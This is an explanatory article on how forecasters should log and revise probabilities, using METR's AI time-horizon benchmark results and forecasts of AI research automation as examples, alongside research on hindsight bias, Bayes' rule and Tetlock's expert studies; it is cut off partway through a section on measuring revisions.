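# How Forecasters Revise Their Probabilities After New Evidence: Forecast Logs and AI Benchmark Results

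## What a forecast log records and why it comes before the evidence

A forecast log is a dated public record in which someone writes down probabilities before a piece of evidence arrives and adds revised probabilities afterwards. Psychologists have mostly studied this practice with questions about elections, wars and other geopolitical events. It also suits artificial intelligence, because new models come out often and test scores follow soon after, which gives readers many chances to see how much a forecaster's probabilities change.

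Suppose a forecaster writes a log entry in July 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI releases its model GPT-5. The entry gives a 70% chance that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, will report a "50% time horizon" of more than two hours for GPT-5. It also gives a 15% chance that AI systems will do all AI research without human help by the end of 2028. In August METR publishes its (real) figure of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the forecaster goes back to the entry. The first claim has come true. The second is still open, but the forecaster lowers its probability to 12% because a much larger jump had seemed possible and didn't happen.

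Each of these percentages is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. The change from 15% to 12% is a revision. A question is resolved when criteria stated in advance settle it. METR's publication resolved the first question, but the second may not be resolved until the end of 2028.

METR measures an AI model's time horizon with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which testers run one model after another. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do them and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, though it has only estimates for some tasks, including most of the longest. It runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length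 at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

GPT-5's two-hour time horizon measures task difficulty in human time, though the name misleads people into thinking it is how long the model can work unattended. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than humans. The model's chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being even on every two-hour task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

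Forecasts on resolved questions are usually graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's 0.7 therefore scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and would have scored 0.49 had METR's figure come in under two hours. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the score in this form, which runs from 0 to 1. Other studies add the squared errors for both possibilities, that the event happens and that it doesn't, so the same forecast scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 2. A score of 0.2 is barely better than always answering 0.5 on the first scale and quite good on the second, so it helps to check which one a study uses.

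A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. A single forecast can't show calibration, and calibration is only part of forecasting skill. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave all ten a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Another forecaster gave five events an 80% chance, and four of them happened, and gave the other five a 20% chance, and one of them happened. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score of 0.16.

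### The score and what it is supposed to tell

Whether METR's figure would exceed two hours is an evidence question, meaning one about the incoming evidence. That evidence is meant to bear on a larger target question, which is whether AI research will run without people by 2028. Forecasters can easily confuse the two, especially after getting the evidence question right.

Suppose two forecasters both gave a 70% chance that GPT-5 would reach the two-hour mark, but one gave a 60% chance of full automation by 2028 and the other gave 5%. METR's figure supports both forecasts equally on the evidence question. At the end of 2028, one forecaster will have done much worse than the other on the target question, and nobody could have told which one from their forecasts of GPT-5's score.

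Such disagreement is reasonable because a long chain of assumptions connects the two. In a METR (2026) note on the limits of the time horizon, one of the measure's main authors warns that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation either, since an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, each requiring more human labor. Horizons also vary by domain, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The benchmark tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most jobs.

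The same note gives an example of how loosely the evidence can constrain the target. In a timelines model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one parameter sets how sharply growth in the horizon will speed up. Changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, so forecasters can agree about every score published so far and still be two decades apart. How far a score should move the target credence depends on its Bayes factor (how many times more probable the score is if the larger claim is true than if it is false), which the next section explains.

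### What an entry needs

An entry should be worded so that a stranger can check it years later without asking its author what it meant. "GPT-5 might be a big step up" is too vague because, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. A reader can't score the sentence, and its author can claim success after almost any outcome.

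The forecaster also has to record who settles the question and what happens if they don't. METR says it may skip releases, and in 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a figure. Without a fallback, a forecast about GPT-5.5's horizon would stay unresolved. The question should also be about METR's published point estimate rather than the "true" horizon, which nobody knows. For example, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

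Forecasters often leave out the version of the benchmark, but a new version can change whether a forecast counts as correct. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from about 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, although the models had not changed. Someone who had forecast "more than three hours" for GPT-5 was wrong in August 2025 but could claim to be right in January 2026 if the log entry named no version. The new version also affects forecasts of the trend, because it shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

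Every entry needs the date it was written and a deadline. Without the date of writing, readers can't tell whether the forecast preceded the evidence or what else the forecaster already knew. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, and METR may publish the results well after a model's release, so a forecast may precede METR's figure but follow a dozen other test results. The deadline keeps the forecaster from claiming that the event just hasn't happened yet, which Tetlock and colleagues call the off-on-timing defense.

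The forecaster next records the probability itself or, for a quantity, a whole distribution. If the forecaster had written only "about two and a half hours", a reader couldn't tell how surprising METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes was. It would be no surprise to someone who thought anything from one to five hours plausible, but a bad miss for someone who was sure to within five minutes.

Recording the reasons for a revision matters because readers otherwise guess at them. Someone skimming the title of Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) might credit GPT-5 with the whole change of view. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post and whose forecasts a later section follows in detail, explained beneath it that the update came mostly from elsewhere,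 and that GPT-5's release had merely prompted him to write up his updates for the year.

Finally, the forecaster should write down which result would change the target credence and roughly by how much, which amounts to a conditional forecast. Without this record, the forecaster can reinterpret the score after seeing it, dismissing a disappointing result as "never a good test" or treating a pleasing one as decisive. Tetlock and colleagues make the same complaint about psychologists, who have plenty of room to decide afterwards what counts as a fair test of a theory. They propose that rival camps commit in advance to how the results will change their confidence.

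Written out properly, the imagined entry gets rather long:

> 20 July 2025. I give a 70% chance that the first 50% time horizon METR publishes for GPT-5 (point estimate, on the task suite in use that day) will exceed 120 minutes. My median is 2 h 40 min, and my 80% range is 1 h 25 min to 5 h. I based this on extrapolating from recent models. The forecast is void if METR publishes nothing by 31 December. I also give a 15% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. I would raise that to about 25% if the time horizon is above 5 h and lower it to about 8% if it is below 1 h 25 min. Otherwise I expect to stay between 12% and 17%.

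The target question is the weak part of the entry because nobody is named to decide whether AI research has become fully automatic, whereas METR can settle the first line. A careful forecaster would also have to spell out a test for full automation. Target questions often lack a named judge and a clear test, which is one reason people prefer to be scored on benchmarks.

### Why the forecast has to come first

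Someone who never wrote down the 70% could still report a number in good faith in September, but such numbers drift toward what happened. People who know an outcome think it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974; journal version 1975) tested the effect on real predictions. Early in 1972, President Nixon was about to visit Peking and, a few months later, Moscow. The researchers asked students at two Israeli universities to give a probability from 0 to 100% for each of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space program. They did not tell the students that there would be a second session. Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the same students to fill in the questionnaire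 again with their original probabilities or, if they couldn't remember them, the ones they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

About three quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had occurred. For events they thought had not occurred, 57% erred in the expected direction, remembering lower probabilities than they had given, but that is too close to half to mean much. The first error was more common after a longer delay, appearing in 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months.

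The lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers show the size of the distortion. By those lines, students remembered a 20% prediction as roughly 61% if they believed the event had happened, and as roughly 20% if they believed it had not. The 61% is rough because unlikely events seldom happened, so some of the medians at that end rest on five answers or fewer. The original predictions were fairly well calibrated, though students believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance did occur. In the predictions as they remembered them, hardly any events given no chance had occurred.

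The researchers also asked students who had missed the first session to reconstruct the predictions they would have made. Their answers leaned the same way, and to about the same degree, as the recollections of students who had attended. Having stated a forecast therefore gave little protection against misremembering it, but a log helps because forecasters can look up what they predicted.

The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which puts the number of participants at 119, retold the study as a warning to intelligence analysts, who rarely appear very surprised by events. According to Collins's summary in *Expert Political judgment*, many of the political experts in Tetlock's long-running study also claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

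Across the whole literature, hindsight bias is weaker than the Nixon numbers might suggest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and called the overall effect small, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. The two results are nearly the same, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real-world events than for almanac questions (such as the distance between two cities), which is mildly encouraging for forecasters.

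Direct replications of a different hindsight experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes the memory design, in which the same person answers before and after learning the outcome, from the hypothetical design, in which one group learns the outcome and tries to answer as if it hadn't. The Nixon study used the memory design, while Fischhoff's other well-known experiment of 1975 used the hypothetical design. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists three attempts to repeat that other experiment. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and two failed. These results raise some doubt about whether knowing an outcome reliably keeps people from answering as if they didn't know it, but that doubt doesn't automatically extend to misremembered forecasts.

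A forecaster may not be able to avoid hindsight bias by trying harder to be honest. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies where researchers had tried to reduce it. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about asking people to think of other ways things could have turned out. But even when this works, it doesn't recover the forecaster's original probability.

Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their studies, meaning they had recorded their hypotheses and analysis plans before seeing the data. Preregistration had essentially no correlation (−0.01) with how expected the results seemed to them afterwards. This is serious evidence against the idea that a written prediction keeps people feeling properly surprised. A log still serves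 its main use, because a reader can check the recorded figure regardless of how expected the result feels.

All this distinguishes a log from a retrospective claim to have updated. Someone who says "GPT-5 moved me from 30% to 45%" holds the 45% now but is recalling the 30% from memory. If their original credence was really 15%, they revised by twice as much as they report. The new credence may still be sensible. Roese and Vohs stress that using an outcome to guide present decisions is ordinary learning, and that the error is reading the outcome back into the past.

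Most of the experiments tested people who had already learned the outcome, but a forecast about 2028 has no outcome yet. The idea that forecasters will remember such a forecast as closer to their current view is partly extrapolation. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) reports that people's memories of their earlier estimates shifted even when they had learned only the true values of other items in the same domain. This suggests that the same might happen to a forecaster who has spent a month reading benchmark scores, since their position is similar. A revision should therefore go into the log as a new dated line beneath the old one, because a forecaster who overwrites the old number has to rely on memory again.

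## What a coherent revision looks like

How far a new line in the log should differ from the one above it depends on what the forecaster believed about the evidence beforehand, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.30 means odds of 0.30/0.70, or 3 to 7. The rule then takes one multiplication:

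> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Suppose that late in 2025, soon after METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at just under five hours, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.30 to H, the claim that AI systems will have automated AI research by the end of 2029. E is the possible finding that the next flagship model's time horizon exceeds six hours. The forecaster thinks E has a probability of 0.5 if H is true, because automation by 2029 would need fast progress about now, and 0.2 if H is false. The Bayes factor is the first probability divided by the second, 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the model passes six hours, the odds on H rise from 3:7 to 7.5:7, which is a probability of 7.5/14.5, or about 0.52.

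If the model falls short, the Bayes factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the odds drop to 1.875 to 7 and the credence to about 0.21.

On the log-odds scale (the natural logarithm of the odds), the multiplication becomes addition. The forecaster starts at −0.85, and a pass adds 0.92 while a miss subtracts 0.47. A second piece of evidence adds its own amount if the two are independent both when H is true and when H is false. Benchmark scores for a single model usually don't meet that condition. A model that does well on METR's tasks will probably do well on other software tests whether or not H is true, so a forecaster who adds the full amount for each test counts the same evidence several times.

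Before the result comes in, the forecaster can also work out how likely E is overall: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29. So there is a 29% chance of moving to 0.52 and a 71% chance of moving to 0.21, and the average of the two, weighted by those chances, is 0.30 again. The reason is simple. Multiplying 0.29 by the unrounded 0.517 gives 0.15, the probability that H and E are both true. Multiplying 0.71 by 0.211 gives another 0.15, the probability that H is true without E. H can't come true in any other way, so the two must add up to the forecaster's present credence in H:

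> P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The same argument works for any number of possible results and any number of revisions. A forecaster's present credence must equal the average of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and many AI forecasters use the name from LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. That post adds that a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. The forecaster here, for example, has a 29% chance of raising their credence by 22 points and a 71% chance of lowering it by 9.

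### What the rule forbids and what it allows

Someone who expects to be more convinced next year, on average over everything they might learn, should raise their credence now. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applies this to people who give less than a one-in-a-thousand chance to "AI doom", his shorthand for an existential catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals. Some of them say they are waiting for a paper in *Nature*. Suppose one of them sees a 10% chance that such a paper will appear and says it would raise their credence above 1%. Their credence today should then be above 0.1% (0.10 × 0.01), even if it would fall to zero without the paper, so they have to change at least one of the three numbers.

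A coherent forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next revision, though people often assume otherwise. Carlsmith gives the example of someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election. They should be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise. The rise would be only one point, though, and the 1% chance of a 99-point fall balances it. In his longer example, written when GPT-6 was far off, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and puts doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence in doom today is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. They have an 80% chance of moving up 8 points and a 20% chance of moving down 32.

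A long run of revisions in one direction can be coherent too. Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 30% chance of failing within three years and thinks the risk stays constant over time. If the company survives, the forecast should fall to about 21% after one year, 11% after two, and zero at the deadline. The forecaster can predict this decline in advance with 70% confidence. There is a 30% chance that the company fails and the forecast jumps to 100% in a day, which would be just as coherent. Many questions about AI have deadlines, so logs will often show months of small reductions that reflect only the passage of time.

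People should usually expect to move toward the answer they already think likelier, since the evidence will probably support it. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, another researcher on AI risk, with an exception. A passenger on a boat heading down a river is 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passenger puts the chance of dying at 8%. There will probably be no sign, and the chance will then rise to 10%. The passenger therefore expects to grow more worried about something that probably won't happen. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI are similar, because the people who hold them think advanced AI is likely and disaster unlikely, and expect no early evidence about whether advanced AI will be disastrous. But the passenger can foresee a rise of only two points. A passenger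 who jumps to 50% on finding no sign has either learned something else or had the wrong number before.

The martingale property also limits how much a small credence is likely to grow. Suppose someone at 5% gives a 60% chance that they will later be at 10% or more. That possibility alone adds at least six points to their expected future credence, which exceeds their current five. In general, the chance of ever reaching x times one's present credence is at most 1/x, so no one should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double. This limit matters most for very small credences. Carlsmith considers someone who puts the probability of doom at 0.00002%, a figure he attributes to the philosopher David Thorstad (who has since called it too generous). This person must give at most a one-in-50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. If they also think the next model will probably be very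 impressive, seeing that it is can't by itself raise their credence to 1%.

Carlsmith's own record is his best evidence that people get this wrong. In 2021 he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives a roughly 8% chance of doom if such AI is built. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more than 8% worried, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He thinks an abstract forecast leaves out the gut reaction people have when they face the real thing, even if it is just what they predicted.

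All of this assumes that forecasters trust their later judgment. Carlsmith mentions people with a phobia of flying, who know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they board. They shouldn't raise it at home to match. The rule applies to revisions that come from learning something, so a forecaster who expects to be tired, frightened or overexcited by a product launch has reason to discount the forecast they will make that day.

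A trend in a log can also look more suspicious in hindsight than it should. In the six-hour example, the forecaster's average credence after the result will be 0.36 if H is true and 0.27 if it is false. People reading the logs in 2030 will know whether H was true, and will see that coherent logs tended to move toward the truth, though the forecasters couldn't have known the direction. One of Carlsmith's readers points to a related case, in which the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson studied financial markets where interest-rate expectations seem to change predictably. The reader suggests that sound updating produces such patterns when the process being forecast shifts slowly, as AI progress may well do. Several years of shortening timelines are therefore weak evidence of a fault unless somebody could have predicted the shortening at the time.

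Noticing a run of revisions in one's own log also doesn't justify jumping to where it seems to lead. In the forum thread *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, one participant warns that a series of revisions may already have overshot, in which case extrapolating it moves the forecaster further from the right answer. Carlsmith gives the example of a person already at 95% who sees Trump rising in the polls and goes straight to 100% to avoid updating predictably later, even though the remaining 5% of doubt was reasonable.

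### Many small steps or a few large ones

Users of the same forum disagreed about how much the probabilities in a coherent log should fluctuate. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that someone who follows the evidence closely should often move by at least one percentage point within a week. Kwa models a credence that starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time, with equal chance, until it reaches 0 or 100%. This takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week.

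A coherent credence that starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0 or 1. This follows from the martingale property: the expected next revision is always zero, whatever came before. A credence that starts at p ends at 1 with probability p and at 0 otherwise, so the average squared distance between start and finish is p(1 − p), or 0.25 for a start at 50%. The martingale property also makes the revisions uncorrelated, so their average squares must add up to the same 0.25. Each one-point step contributes 0.01² = 0.0001, and 0.25/0.0001 = 2,500. By the same calculation, a start at 20% takes 1,600 steps on average and a start at 1% takes 99.

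A commenter named Lawrence accepted the sum but disputed what follows from it. A revision's contribution grows with the square of its size, so ten-point steps would use up the 0.25 in 25 steps. Averages also mislead, because a credence that starts at 1% has a 50% chance of falling to zero on its first step, and the average of 99 steps comes from a few very long series. He also gave a case with hardly any visible movement, in which someone at 50% thinks doom, if it comes, is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, and expects no warning. Their credence falls by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and it never moves a full point in a week unless the disaster happens.

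Kwa replied that his conclusion doesn't need such regular steps. The American stock market, for example, moves in bursts, yet a 1% change in a week is common and a 10% change happens only a couple of times a decade. He and Lawrence eventually agreed that some models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't, that Lawrence's no-warning model rarely fits a well-informed forecaster, and that nobody should aim for a quota of small updates. Kwa thinks there is enough AI news to make frequent small revisions reasonable. Lawrence wasn't sure this holds for most people, but thought it plausible for someone who learns a lot about AI in an average week.

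Their agreement seems right, and it means that how often someone revises is weak evidence of coherence by itself. In the six-hour example, the initial uncertainty about H is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The benchmark result removes about 0.019 of that on average, or 9%, so even a score with a Bayes factor of 2.5 leaves H largely unsettled. A coherent forecaster can revise only when METR publishes, which produces a few jumps, or can read every system card and early user report about the same model and make part of the revision in small steps before METR's figure appears.

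A credence that repeatedly swings back and forth is harder to defend. Another of Carlsmith's readers calculates how likely such swings can be for a coherent forecaster who alternates between 20% and 30%. From 20%, the chance of reaching 30% is at most 2/3 (20/30). From 30%, the chance of returning to 20% is at most 7/8 (70/80, using the probabilities that the claim is false). Ten full swings, up and back, therefore have a probability of at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, which is under half a percent. Carlsmith reports that he and others do swing like this about doom, depending on the day. Grace attributes this to people being able to hold only some of the evidence in mind at once. If so, the daily number is a noisy measurement of a steadier opinion, and a forecaster might do better to log an average of several days. The next section covers how to measure such swings by comparing a log's movement with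 its uncertainty reduction.

### Conditional forecasts are revisions written in advance

The forecaster in the six-hour example can write down both conditional forecasts, 0.52 and 0.21, before METR publishes its result. Once the result is out, the forecaster adopts the forecast that matches it, and a reader can check whether they did.

Writing them down also exposes incoherence immediately, because the branches, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the headline number. In the previous section's imagined log entry of July 2025, the author gave a 15% chance to full automation by the end of 2028, and planned to move to 25% if GPT-5's horizon was above five hours and to 8% if it was below 1 hour 25 minutes. Those were the ends of an 80% range, so each tail has a chance of about 10% if the author split the remainder evenly. The tails contribute 2.5 and 0.8 points to the average, which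 leaves 11.7 points for the middle 80%, or an average credence of 14.6% there. The author expected to stay between 12% and 17% in that case, so the entry is coherent. If the author had planned to move to 17% after any result in the middle range, the branches would have averaged nearly 17% and the 15% would have been too low.

Stating the two likelihoods (0.5 if H is true, 0.2 if it is false) takes more work than stating the two revised credences, but it shows a reader where the revision comes from. People tend to skip the second likelihood. A fast-timelines forecaster naturally asks whether their own view predicted the score, but if a slow-timelines view gave that score the same probability, the Bayes factor is 1 and the forecaster should not revise.

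Carlsmith describes what goes wrong when a forecaster writes a conditional forecast without really imagining the condition. Suppose someone says now that they would put doom at 20% if GPT-6 turned out scary smart. They therefore agree that, in that event, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom happens. When the model arrives, they are terrified and put doom at 50%, so they are now selling a ticket they value at $50 for $30. Setting aside whether anyone could collect after doom, a buyer who foresaw the fright could make money from them. The mistake would also have distorted their overall forecast. If they gave an 80% chance to GPT-6 being scary smart and put doom at 10% otherwise, that forecast would have been 18% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%), while their later judgement implied 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%).

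### Tetlock's reputational bets

Forecasters may write down a revision and then fail to make it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in the study behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to Tetlock and colleagues. In one part of the project, experts made what he called reputational bets. Each expert stated how confident they were in their own account of the forces at work in a country or conflict, how likely an outcome was if that account was right, and how likely it was if a rival account was right. Those numbers determine the Bayesian revision for each outcome. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock asked the experts again how confident they were and compared the change with the Bayesian revision.

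He divided the experts by style of thinking, using labels borrowed from Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes piece together many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas. Collins reports that when a result surprised them, foxes revised their probabilities by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after an outcome that should have made them less confident.

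An invented example shows how large the shortfall is. An expert is 80% confident in her account of a country's politics. She gives an outcome a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rivals are, and the outcome happens. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should drop to 57%. A typical fox would stop at about 67% and a typical hedgehog at about 76%. The hedgehog's revision would make sense only if the outcome were about 1.3 times as likely on her rivals' account as on her own, rather than the three times she had stated.

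Collins also reports that few experts spontaneously considered how likely an event would be if their own view was wrong. When Tetlock broke down their predictions, he found that they had almost always based the odds on their own interpretation alone. That may explain part of the shortfall, since someone who hasn't thought about the rival view has little sense of how much a result should lower their confidence in their own. Public embarrassment is a less likely cause because Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, though Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment, status and group loyalty do most to keep people from changing their minds.

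The experts justified not changing their minds with what Tetlock calls belief-system defences. Many said that the outcome they had predicted had almost happened, or just hadn't happened yet. CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, also lists bad luck in its summary of the chapter. Some said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger is safer than missing it. Some hedgehogs said that the questions covered too short a period for the great trends to show. Collins notes that forecasters who had started out thinking they were good at forecasting ended up sounding like radical sceptics about it.

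None of these defences is absurd. A coup that narrowly fails is better evidence of a weak government than no coup at all. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) treats it as an open question whether such defences are rational, how often experts use them, and how well they protect confidence. The case against them is that experts used them selectively. Hardly anyone who claimed a near miss accepted the same defence from rivals whose predictions had failed. The "right mistake" defence is about how much harm different errors do, so it might justify a forceful warning, but it gives no reason to keep believing the warning was accurate. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this defence, the hedgehogs still did worse. The hedgehogs also believed in different and incompatible long-run trends, so at most a few of them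 could be right.

The 59% and 19% figures may overstate how far the experts fell short, because Tetlock measured them against their own stated likelihoods, which may have been exaggerated. Somebody filling in a long questionnaire might say "three times as likely" when a careful answer would have been 1.5, and then revise sensibly by the smaller amount. This could account for much of the foxes' gap, but not for revisions in the wrong direction, because weakening a Bayes factor shrinks the revision without reversing it.

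Tetlock still thinks the method is worth using. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) would add scorecards that reward rival schools of thought for honouring such bets. This is a sensible addition because the original experts often failed to honour their bets.

### When a forecaster may abandon an earlier conditional forecast

A forecaster who doesn't follow their own conditional forecast may have a good reason, because what happens always includes details that the written condition left out. "The horizon exceeds six hours" might come true at seven hours with a clean evaluation, or at seven hours with a report that the developer had trained the model on tasks much like METR's. If the forecaster thinks such a report is twice as likely if H is false (say 20% against 10%, given a pass), the report has a Bayes factor of 0.5. Multiplying this by the original 2.5 gives 1.25, which raises the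 credence from 0.30 to only 0.35 instead of 0.52.

Lowering the credence to 0.35 after a report of special training is an ordinary application of Bayes' rule to more evidence than the log entry mentioned, and the forecaster should do it. But the 0.52 was already an average over all the details that might accompany a pass, so a pass without such a report should raise the credence slightly, to about 0.55. Forecasters who cite the details only when they want to move less leave out this second adjustment. Over many results, unforeseen details should strengthen the evidence about as much as they weaken it, so a forecaster whose log cites only details that weaken it is making excuses.

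The other reason is that the earlier likelihoods were bad. Carlsmith illustrates this with a dialogue about whether the next president will be a potato. Pressed for a number, the speaker says one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. A pedant objects that a coherent person should have been nearly certain never to make so large a change. The objection is silly because neither number was based on worked-out beliefs about potatoes or future evidence. Carlsmith thinks the same can be true of numbers about AI. A sceptic at 0.00002% who is now inclined to say 20% shouldn't give a lower number just to stay consistent with the earlier one. It is better to say "oops", as Carlsmith did about his own 5% estimate.

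It seems right for forecasters to correct their likelihoods when they discover a mistake, but doing so makes a log less informative. If forecasters can always decide after the result that their likelihoods were poor, their conditional forecasts don't commit them to any particular revision, and Tetlock's hedgehogs could have given the same excuse for every forecast they got wrong.

We can tell the two apart by applying the correction to the result that didn't happen. Suppose the model passes six hours, and the forecaster then decides that 0.2 was far too low for the chance of a pass if H is false, because the existing trend made a pass fairly likely anyway. They change it to 0.4, so the Bayes factor becomes 1.25 and the credence goes to 0.35. With the new likelihood, a miss would also have been weaker evidence than they said, and would have lowered the credence to 0.26 instead of 0.21. A forecaster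 who believes the correction has to accept both changes, and should use the corrected likelihoods for the next model too, whatever its score.

Someone who discounts only the unwelcome results is incoherent, and the size of the error can be calculated. Imagine a sceptic about automation who starts at 0.30 with the original likelihoods. They would find a reason to stop at 0.35 after any pass but would take the full drop to 0.21 after a miss. Their expected credence after the result is 0.29 × 0.35 + 0.71 × 0.21, or about 0.25. They can therefore already foresee an average fall of five points, which the martingale property forbids. An enthusiast who explains away every miss has the same problem in the other direction. Carlsmith overheard one such person in 2018, who would accept empirical arguments for concern about AI but only a priori arguments for comfort.

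A forecaster who departs from the update implied by their earlier likelihoods should log the new likelihoods and the reason for the change. If that reason was available when they made the original forecast, overlooking it was a mistake in that forecast, even if the new credence is an improvement. If they repeatedly have to shrink their updates after surprising scores, their stated Bayes factors are too strong, and they should set the next ones closer to 1 before the score arrives.

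## Measuring the size and direction of revisions

The simplest measure of a revision is the change in percentage points. In the six-hour example, the forecaster goes from 30% to 52% when the model passes, a revision of 22 points. This is the natural unit for bets, because a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true gains $22 in value. But the change in points is a poor guide to how strong the forecaster thinks the evidence is. Revisions from 1% to 3% and from 50% to 52% are both two points, but the first roughly triples the odds, while the second raises them by only 8%.

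The change in log-odds is a better measure here. For the move from 30% to 52% it is about 0.92, the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor of 2.5. For the move from 1% to 3% it is 1.12, and for the move from 50% to 52% it is 0.08. A reader who assumes that the forecaster followed Bayes' rule can calculate the Bayes factor from the two published probabilities. Near 0% and 100%, however, rounding can change the log-odds substantially. A forecaster who rounds to whole percentages and writes "1%" may mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. That range spans 1.1 in log-odds, more than the revision after the six-hour result. An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds.

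Neither figure shows whether the forecaster revised too much. Judging that requires a correct revision to compare with, which an experiment can provide. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed 118 people grids of 100 black and white squares and asked for the chance that a randomly chosen square was white. They then gave a test result about the square's colour, which was right 60% of the time for some people and 80% for others, and asked again. Knowing the test's accuracy, they could calculate the Bayesian answer from each person's starting estimate. Their first measure is the number of points by which the person overshot that answer, negative if the person fell short. Their second measure divides the first by the size of the Bayesian revision.

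Suppose the forecaster in the six-hour example had stopped at 40% after a pass. The correct answer was 51.7%, so they would have fallen short by 11.7 points, or 54% of the correct revision (a ratio of −0.54). A ratio below −1 means the forecaster moved in the wrong direction. About 27% of answers in the grid experiment did this, so an average ratio can combine answers that moved too little with answers that moved the wrong way.

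Chan and colleagues also use a model by the economist David Grether, which splits the error in two:

> log-odds after = a × log of the Bayes factor + b × log-odds before

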